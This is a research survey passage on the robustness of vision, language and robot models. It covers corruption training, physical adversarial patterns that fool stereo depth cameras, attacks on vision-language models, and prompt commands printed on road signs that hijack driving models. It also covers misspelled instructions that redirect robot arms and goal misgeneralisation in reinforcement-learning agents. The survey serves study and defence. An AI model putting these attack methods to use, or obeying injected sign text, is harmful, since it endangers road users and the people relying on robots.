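Training with noise made the network more accurate on another kind of noise and on frosted-glass blur, but much less accurate on fog and contrast changes. Adversarial training had the same drawback. Ford and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. The same tradeoff occurs with larger images. When Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with noise, its accuracy rose from 45% to 70% on Gaussian noise but fell from 57% to 47% on fog.

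They explain this in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carrying fine detail. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so Gaussian noise, which affects all frequencies equally, swamps the fine detail first. Fog and changes in contrast mainly alter the broad areas. A network trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail and depend on the broad areas, which makes it vulnerable when fog changes them.

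Other experiments support this account. Networks trained and tested only on the high frequencies of ImageNet pictures, which are nearly invisible to people, still classified more than 50% correctly, so fine detail contains information that ordinary networks can use. When noise was limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained ones.

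But frequency is not all that matters. Training with random noise that has the same mix of frequencies as fog did not help with fog, and it reduced accuracy on the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the information in photographs.

Varied training carries over much better. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in the table, and on all but one of the 15 in the full test. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues left out one corruption at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. This beat ordinary training on 12 of the 13 corruptions they tried, and raised accuracy on frosted glass from 56.8% to 85.0%. Some of that success is unsurprising, because a network trained on one kind of noise or blur has already seen something similar to the others.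 The gain was less than one percentage point on fog, which is not similar to any other corruption in the set.

The way results are averaged can change which training method looks better. Adversarial training raised average accuracy over the corruptions from 77% to 81%, but its mCE was 108, worse than the 100 that the ordinary network scores as the baseline. The two measures differ because mCE compares errors as ratios. Errors on fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 27%, which outweighed larger absolute reductions on corruptions where the ordinary network already made many errors. AutoAugment did best on both measures, with an average accuracy of 86% and an mCE of 64.

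A later summary in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) says that the benefit of training on specific corruptions doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but that starting from a model pretrained on a very large dataset can help substantially.

### From artificial corruption to new photographs

Most distribution shifts arise because someone takes different photographs, not because a program adds noise or fog. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions to examine whether robustness to artificial changes helps with these natural shifts.

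They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses far more. The researchers fitted a curve β that predicts a typical model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test, and defined effective robustness as

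ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − β(accuracy on the standard test)

A model with ρ = 0 does as well as its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

The main test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Several models that withstood corruptions or attacks unusually well did no better than expected on the new photographs.

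Robustness did carry over to some other natural changes. One test took groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame in each group. On two such collections, adversarially trained models did 6.7 and 4.9 points better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much like the perturbations used in training. But adversarial training also lowered ordinary accuracy, and on the first collection adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the standard version.

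Results were more clearly positive on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. A model trained on images altered with DeepAugment and AugMix did 11.2 points better than expected. One adversarially trained model did 22.7 points better than expected, and 5.7 points better than the same model without adversarial training.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2, so the extra data made it no more robust than its accuracy would predict. When Taori and colleagues trained models on smaller and smaller subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. This suggests that variety matters more than quantity, though they tested only datasets smaller than ImageNet.

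Models trained on web-scale data have since become much better at handling natural shifts too, but models that are robust to image corruption still aren't always robust to natural shifts, or vice versa. The comparison in *DINOv3* includes ObjectNet, a dataset of everyday objects in varied scenes.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Accuracy on renditions | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
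|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 91.1% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 does well on every test. DINOv2 handles corrupted images better than SigLIP 2 but is 12 points less accurate on ObjectNet, though the two differ by only 1.8 points on ordinary images.

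## Printed objects, newer vision models, robots and people

Most of the attacks described so far changed the pixel values in an image file after the camera had taken the picture. Someone who wants to fool a car or a security camera usually can't access that file. They can change the scene instead, for example by sticking a printed pattern on an object, but the camera then photographs the result.

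### Getting past the camera

A camera almost never records an object the same way twice. As a car drives towards a road sign, the sign grows in the picture, tilts and passes in and out of shade. Printers also can't reproduce every colour. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values can easily be lost when it is printed and then photographed.

The usual solution is to include these changes in the search. Let t stand for one random change, such as a slight rotation combined with dimmer light. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage on average:

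maximise over δ: average over t of loss(θ, t(x + δ), y)

At each step, the search draws a few random changes, computes the gradient under each one, and follows the average. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

A linear classifier shows what averaging does to the pattern. Suppose it looks at a row of 1,000 pixels, and its weights are the sum of a fine pattern and a coarse one. The fine pattern alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 from one pixel to the next. The coarse pattern alternates between +0.02 and −0.02 every ten pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 raises the score most by matching the signs of the fine pattern, which adds 2.0. But if the camera shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign, and the score falls by 2.0 instead.

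If the attacker averages the gradient over both camera positions, the fine pattern cancels out and the coarse one remains. Following the coarse pattern moves the score by 0.4 in the first position and 0.32 in the second. The attack still has an effect after the shift, but it is much weaker. To move the score by at least 2.0 in both positions, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 0.125, or about 32 brightness steps.

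This helps explain why physical attacks tend to use bold patterns. The attacker usually limits the pattern's area rather than the change to each pixel, so budgets such as 8/255 don't apply. People notice the pattern but still recognise the object.

In an early demonstration in 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network with printed spectacle frames. They had full access to the network and searched for a single pattern that worked across several photographs of the wearer, penalising abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer can't produce. According to Buckner, the network mistook a 40-year-old man in these frames for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

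Flat patterns work less well when the viewing angle and distance vary a lot. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) therefore covers a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture to fool networks that estimate distance from a single image. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) does the same for systems with two cameras, and also makes the object blend into the background. It reports that the texture worked in varied light and weather, and led a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

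### Stripes and distance

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses placed side by side. A nearby object appears in clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears in almost the same position. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift between the two pictures, the distance to the object is

Z = f · B / d

To find d, the software takes a small piece of the left picture and searches along the same row of the right picture for the best match. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, the back of a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 20 or 40 pixels matches about as well as the correct 30, so the software may report a distance of 15 or 7.5 metres.

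Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, turned this ambiguity into an attack. They used simple repeating patterns, rather than a gradient search, to control fairly precisely how far away an obstacle seemed. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With the ZED2, a popular commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

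According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same failure without an attacker.

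This failure has a different cause from most of the others described so far. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found it in three deep networks and a system that combines stereo with laser measurements, but also in two standard matching algorithms that involve no learning, whose errors can't come from training data. A striped surface offers several good matches, and the networks seem to have the same problem because they do the same task. The group's proposed defence therefore checks for several similar matches, instead of training a network on more pictures of stripes.

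Repetition alone isn't always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the same ambiguity, but when its researchers put a plain repeated pattern on a small patch 7 metres away, the network estimated its distance at 7.1 metres. They had to search for a particular arrangement of gaps to make the attack work. The Florida researchers say a small pattern can be enough if placed strategically. The spacing of the pattern relative to the camera's pixels may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different set-ups.

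*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also avoids tuning individual pixels. It builds patches from repeated blocks, many small holes and sharp edges, which had worked well in digital tests. To test the patches, the researchers drove a small ground vehicle towards each one until it was 2 metres away, collecting about 144 pairs of pictures per test. The vehicle's cameras were 1.8 metres above the ground, about the height of a typical SUV.

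A second camera does not reliably catch a fault in the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Where the scratch produced a streak of light in the picture, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real surface was 21 metres away.

### Models that describe pictures

Vision-language models generate text answers to questions about pictures. Many consist of an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that processes those lists. The encoder is often CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions.

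In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked one such system, LLaVA-1.5, with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They had all of its weights, so they could follow the gradient from the wording of the answer back to the pixels. Each test used 500 pictures. One task was to write a caption, which they scored with CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption matches ones people wrote. CIDEr isn't a percentage and can exceed 100. Another task was to answer questions that require outside knowledge.

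The table compares the standard CLIP encoder with one of the same size that was adversarially trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. The stronger attack tried to steer the model away from each of several correct captions or answers. It then used more precise arithmetic to retry the pictures on which it had failed.

| Attack (l-infinity budget) | Captions, standard encoder | Questions, standard encoder | Captions, robust encoder | Questions, robust encoder |
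|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121.3 | 56.3% | 120.3 | 53.8% |
| 4/255 | 12.9 | 11.7% | 102.3 | 47.9% |
| 8/255 | 6.3 | 8.1% | 81.0 | 35.4% |
| 8/255, stronger attack | 1.6 | 0% | 53.1 | 26.6% |

With the standard encoder, adding a language model did not remove the weakness found in 2013. Changing each pixel value by four brightness steps ruined nearly all of the captions. With the same limit on pixel changes, the stronger attack cut the robust encoder's caption score by another third, which shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attacker's effort.

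An attacker can also choose the model's output. Malik and colleagues took 25 pictures and tried to make the model produce three particular captions for each. With the standard encoder, the attack succeeded nearly every time, though each attempt took 10,000 steps.

Smaller perturbations also cause errors unrelated to the picture. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited perturbations to 2/255, and the standard model still described a crane lifting a slab of concrete as a man in camouflage sitting on a lawn mower.

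Like the fine pattern in the linear example, these perturbations are fragile. When Malik's group added random noise to each picture before passing it to the standard model, the model recovered much of its performance, and its answers on ordinary pictures got only slightly worse. The cosine similarity between the encoder's output for an attacked picture and for the original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged over noisy versions of the picture during the search. But the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't help against an attacker who knows everything about the defence and adapts to it.

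All of these figures are for attackers who had the model's weights. The public can use a closed model but not download it, so an attacker has to make the perturbation on another model and hope it also works on the closed one, or develop it by sending the closed model many queries. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which perturbed pictures caused errors in closed models too, but we can't infer how often that happens from success on an open model.

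Other attacks on closed models use words that the model can read. MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma. Ecco come* describes tests of commands on road signs, using OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and the open InternVL. The success rate for driving reached 81.8%. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, adds that whether the command worked could depend on the sign's colours.

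None of these models is close to the frontier at the end of 2026. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. The strongest current models are closed, so outside researchers can't run the attacks in the table on them. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on blurred and noisy pictures, but that is weak evidence that they would withstand an attack that searches for the most damaging change.

### Robots that follow instructions

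A vision-language-action model receives a camera picture and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's next few movements. The robot carries them out, takes a new picture, and sends it to the model with the same instruction. A small error can therefore change every later picture the model receives.

Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the worst possible small change to a robot's instruction. In their main example, the robot is told to put a bowl on a stove, and the attacker wants it on a plate. The altered instruction must stay close to the original and not mention the plate. One permitted version is "put the bowl on the staove", which misspells one word. The attack counts as successful only if the bowl ends up on the plate and not on the stove.

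To find such an instruction, the researchers start with a collection of pictures. For each one, they record how the model would move if told openly to use the plate, and how it would move if given the original instruction. They then score each candidate misspelling by how much closer the resulting movements are to the first set than to the second. They test the best candidates in complete trial runs, add the pictures from those runs to the collection, and search again. They add the new pictures because a misspelling that looks promising in the first picture may send the arm somewhere the earlier pictures didn't cover.

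They also prove a limit on how far the robot can end up from the attacker's goal. Let e₀, e₁, … be the differences, at each of K steps, between what the robot does and what it would do if it were following the attacker's goal. The final gap is at most

L · (α^(K−1) · e₀ + α^(K−2) · e₁ + … + e_(K−1))

where L and α describe how strongly movements and earlier positions affect later positions. If α is 1.1 and there are 50 steps, the first difference counts about 107 times as much as the last. The formula gives only an upper limit, but it shows why a slightly different first reach can matter so much.

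The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine model designs the group tested, and it also worked on physical robots. The attacker must first run many trial instructions on the same model, so these results apply to models that the attacker can copy or use freely. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that a defence had to convert the whole command to a standard form, and that cleaning up the surface of the text was not enough.

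Ordinary changes can do as much damage as a deliberate attack. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 study of robot models in simulation, varied the camera position, the layout of objects, the lighting and several other conditions without searching for the worst case. Modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting pose cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Worryingly, rewording the instruction had little effect because the models tended to ignore it altogether. They had probably learned a shortcut. If each scene in the training data goes with one task, a model can work out the task from the picture without using the text.

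Puthumanaillam's group first checked that the robot would go to the plate if someone openly told it to, so their results come from cases where the model does respond to its instructions. This may help explain why a misspelling can redirect their robot while another robot ignores a completely new sentence.

### Do adversarial images affect people?

Researchers can't run a gradient search on a person, so they make a perturbation that fools networks and test whether it also fools people. Attackers can use the same method on a closed model.

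Elsayed and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations on people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and added a first layer to the networks that imitated the blur of the human eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual 8. People saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

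People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check whether the perturbation simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers turned it upside down before adding it. People then made fewer mistakes, so the direction of the change mattered to people too. In another test, the picture showed something that belonged to neither class, and people still leaned towards the class the perturbation was meant to suggest.

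The short viewing time limits what this result shows about everyday vision. Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two versions of the same photograph, such as one of a vase, with one version altered to make networks call it a cat and the other to make them call it something else. They asked which version looked more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, and people often felt they were guessing, but they picked the "cat" version more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 brightness steps.

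This effect is much weaker than the one on networks. A network given the altered vase confidently answers "cat", while a person who has to choose between two vases leans slightly towards one of them. None of these people would have called the vase a cat if asked what it was.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures and asked them to guess which label a computer had given each one. Many of the pictures were nonsense patterns that networks confidently label as objects, so there was no original photograph and no perturbation budget. With two labels to choose from, people picked the computer's label about three-quarters of the time, compared with half by chance. They still did better than chance with 48 labels. Buckner reports the researchers' explanation that networks may judge what a picture looks like much as people do, but be unable to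 distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

The size of this agreement is disputed. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and ran five new experiments. They found much weaker and more variable agreement than Zhou and Firestone had reported, and it depended on which pictures and alternative labels the researchers chose. People did not agree with the networks at all on pictures made by some well-known methods.

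The largest effects on people come from perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared these with perturbations made with ordinary networks, keeping both equally small in the l2 norm. Perturbations from the ordinary networks hardly changed what people reported seeing, while those from the adversarially trained networks changed it strongly. The researchers could also use the latter to steer people towards a category of their choice.

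People do misread some images very close to ones they read correctly, at least at the perturbation budgets used in this study, which partly answers a question left open by the theorems on high-dimensional geometry. The result also complicates the definition of an adversarial example, which requires that the right answer stay the same. Researchers usually check this by asking what people see, so if people see a different object after the change, a network that agrees with them has arguably not made a mistake.

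The contrast between the two kinds of network fits the account based on non-robust features. An attack can fool an ordinary network by changing only fragile patterns that people mostly can't see, but to fool an adversarially trained network it has to change patterns that are harder to fake. People seem to use many of these harder-to-fake patterns too.

### Mistakes, artefacts or knowledge

Buckner argues that we shouldn't be too quick to call it a mistake when a network uses these fragile patterns. A pattern that people can't see may still be a real property of the world. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in feathers that look dull to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts could fail to understand why a mating display works.

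Buckner speculates that something similar may happen in science. In its first appearance at a protein-folding competition, the network AlphaFold beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He suggests that networks may predict folding so well because they detect patterns along the whole protein chain that are too complicated for a person to take in. If those patterns resemble non-robust features, a scientist who discarded every fragile feature that people can't perceive might discard useful knowledge too.

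The other possibility is that the pattern is an artefact, like a lens flare. Buckner gives another example from when he lived in Germany. Sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, and nothing else did. The jagged shapes he saw were therefore a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not a property of the forest.

He proposes telling the two apart by checking whether changing the pattern changes anything else. Medicine for the migraine, for example, would not affect the trees. This test may work for proteins, where a scientist could alter part of the chain and watch how it folds. It is less useful for photographs, because editing any part of a picture, even a cat's ears, does not change the real cat.

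His suggestion to look for the same pattern with very different learning methods is easier to follow here, because human vision is about as different from an image classifier as any available method. Veerabadran's group concluded that their effect probably comes from statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to, rather than from a network's design. Those patterns are therefore less likely to be artefacts of networks.

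We can learn little from the same test about perturbations that don't affect people, including most of those that Gaziv and colleagues made with ordinary networks. These could be artefacts, or they could be like the bird's feathers, real but invisible to us. People wouldn't respond in either case, so human experiments can't distinguish between the two. Experiments that trained new networks on altered images are more informative, because they showed that some of these patterns predict the label in photographs the networks had never seen.

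A cue can also be real and still lead to a wrong answer. Buckner notes that there is often no fact about what an artificial image "really" depicts, which seems right for the nonsense patterns that Zhou and Firestone used. His point is less convincing for an altered photograph of a vase, because the camera recorded an actual vase. The faint pattern added to the photograph may well be common in photographs of cats, but a network that answers "cat" is still wrong about what was photographed.

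## Language models and agents trained by reinforcement learning

The misspelled instructions that redirected a robot arm suggest that language models and agents share at least some of the weaknesses of image classifiers, even though they take different inputs and produce text or a sequence of actions instead of a label.

### What counts as a small change to text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the norms used to measure changes to images don't work for text.

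Counting the changed tokens is one alternative, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the single token "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, while adding a hundred-token paragraph about the weather to a maths problem doesn't change the answer. Researchers therefore usually limit what the attacker may edit and require that the right answer stay the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let an attacker add 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text, such as an email, and checked whether a classifier built from a language model changed its answer. The added tokens can't affect the right answer in two of their tasks, and the researchers checked a random sample by hand for the others.

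An attacker who adds ten tokens from a list of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷ options, too many to try. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem for the defender. People can judge whether a particular edit preserves the right answer, but nobody can list all such edits in advance. For images, defenders can at least define a set to train against, such as every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

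Crafted inputs can also defeat a language model's safety training, so that it answers requests it should refuse.

### Shortcuts in language models

In inference tasks, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019 that models of the time often relied on word overlap as a shortcut. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, so a model using this shortcut would wrongly answer that the second follows from the first.

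Sentence structure can also act as an accidental cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 language models on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, with wording that gave no hint of the subject area. They then asked the models about the same facts using either the usual pattern or one from another subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

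| Wording of the prompt | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words of opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 13% | 24% |
| Reworded with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model gave the trained answer just as often when the words meant the opposite, which suggests that the words had little effect on its answer. But it mostly failed on random words, so the pattern alone was not enough. Larger models were not clearly better, since the drop in the first row was 51 points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest. However, real text rarely ties one pattern to one subject this strictly.

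The evidence from finished models is weaker. In judging the mood of tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% to 36% when the pattern was "from another area". But Shaib and colleagues could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as "from another area" if it had not. A model that fails on one wording will probably also fail when a synonym replaces a word, so some drop is likely even without a shortcut. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

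In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested language models with CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with a medium amount of reasoning. But a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, reached 86.8% using features such as the question's length and whether the first probability was larger than the second. For one type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not".

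The researchers then deleted text that a person would need to work out the answer. When they removed the description of what causes what, five leading models' scores fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 percentage points. In separate tests, they kept that description but deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

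Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from copies of its questions online. This is an inference, because the companies don't publish their training data. On CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another group, every GPT model they tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. That fits their explanation, but the random forest scored 79.1% there, so the GPT models can't be relying on quite the same features as the forest. GPT-5.6 Sol also did no better than GPT-3.5, even with extra reasoning, which is odd. The benchmark or the prompt, which asked for a one-word answer, may be partly responsible.

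### Irrelevant text in reasoning problems

Putting an unrelated document in front of a maths problem doesn't change the answer. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of useless text to problems from 11 existing tests: a random document, a random chat, or a passage that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition for school students.

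| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Passage resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.0% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

The competition has only 30 questions, so a drop of six percentage points is about two questions. The losses were much larger on tasks where the model had to find the answer in documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one such task fell from 84% to 33% when the added passage resembled the question.

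The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is for the small model in the last row. It comes from a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores most of the weight. That model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%, which pulled the whole average down. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45%, from 48.5% to 26.8%, which is still a large drop for text that a person could skip.

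Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a document search and a calculator. The tools helped when no text was added, but when text was added, the models did worse with tools than without them. The researchers suggest that models rely on whatever a tool returns, and that an early mistake affects later steps.

Irrelevant details can reduce accuracy more when they look like part of the problem. On *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school math problems in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when two irrelevant details, each containing a number, were added to each problem.

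Irrelevant information affects some newer models much less. *QMFOL* (2026) adds increasing numbers of irrelevant rules to logic puzzles. Between puzzles with no irrelevant rules and those with the most, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4, but from 85.9% to 76.6% for a model listed as Claude-S-4-6. The open model Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, about 26%. Its accuracy hardly changed in a control experiment on text length, so the content of the extra rules caused the drop.

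Larger models seem to withstand distractors better than smaller ones in the same family. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), going from 1 to 50 distractors on maths problems cut accuracy by 16.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.5 for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 for Qwen3-14B. But Gemma3-12B, which is nearly as large as Qwen3-14B, lost 11 points.

### How a cue becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sometimes receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before the reward. The reward does not indicate which part of the situation made those actions good.

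Suppose an agent answers factual questions by searching the web, and every factual question in training happens to carry a tag. The agent searches with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is

s = −3 + w_fact + w_tag

The first weight counts only if the question is factual, and the second only if the tag is present. After each rewarded search, a basic learning rule raises the weight of every feature that was present by

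η · R · (1 − p)

where η is the step size and R is the reward. The two features always appear together, so their weights grow equally. If both start at 0 and reach 3, the agent searches on 95% of tagged factual questions. It also searches on 50% of maths problems that carry the tag, compared with 5% of those that don't. Nothing in training corrects this, because no maths problem in training had the tag.

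Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such a habit in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end, although the levels varied a great deal. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

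In an unfamiliar level, the agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used these skills to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm while pursuing the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. This small difference could arise entirely because the trained agent is better at staying alive.

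More varied training fixed the problem in this game. The agent did far better when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But how much variety is needed depends on the task. When Langosco's group trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for that corner until they scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

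### Unnecessary web searches

The example of the agent with the tagged questions simplifies a real experiment. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. One cue was a line that looked like an entry in a web index.

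To measure the shortcut, the researchers gave the trained model the same maths problems with and without the cue and subtracted one search rate from the other. The model searched on 40.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with the web-index line and on 0.9% without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without, because the model could ignore what it found. A test that checked only final answers would not have revealed this shortcut.

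Adding programming cues to the maths problems did not produce a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues point out that the model got much better at factual questions during training but hardly improved at maths, so it had learned little about Python that a cue could become associated with. If they are right, an agent may become more prone to such shortcuts as it gets better at using a tool. The meaning of the cue mattered too. When they added the programming cues to factual questions instead, searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points.

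They also varied how reliably the cue went with factual questions, using an instruction to put the answer between special tags as the cue.

| Share of cue-bearing questions that were factual | Extra searches on hard maths problems (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference, but here more than half of the effect remained even with exceptions in 20% of the questions that contained the cue. The sharp change between 80% and 70% may not be a real threshold, since each figure comes from a single training run.

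The remedy is to base the reward on the decision whether to search as well as on the answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5. This cut the search rate on maths problems to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy held up. Searching never helps on these problems, so the accuracy results don't show whether the penalty also discourages useful searches.

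Agents that store notes on past tasks can carry an accidental correlation from one task to the next, because the search that finds useful notes also finds misleading ones. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) tested this on simulated household chores. Adding a memory system called A-Mem to the model Qwen3.6-27B raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 76.3%. But when the notes contained a pattern whose real cause was never recorded, the agent's rate of relying on that pattern rose from 7.3% to 61.8%.

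### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, unlike in the CoinRun and tool-use experiments, an opponent is always trying to make the agent fail. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program only to beat KataGo.

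The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights and could only place stones or pass. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

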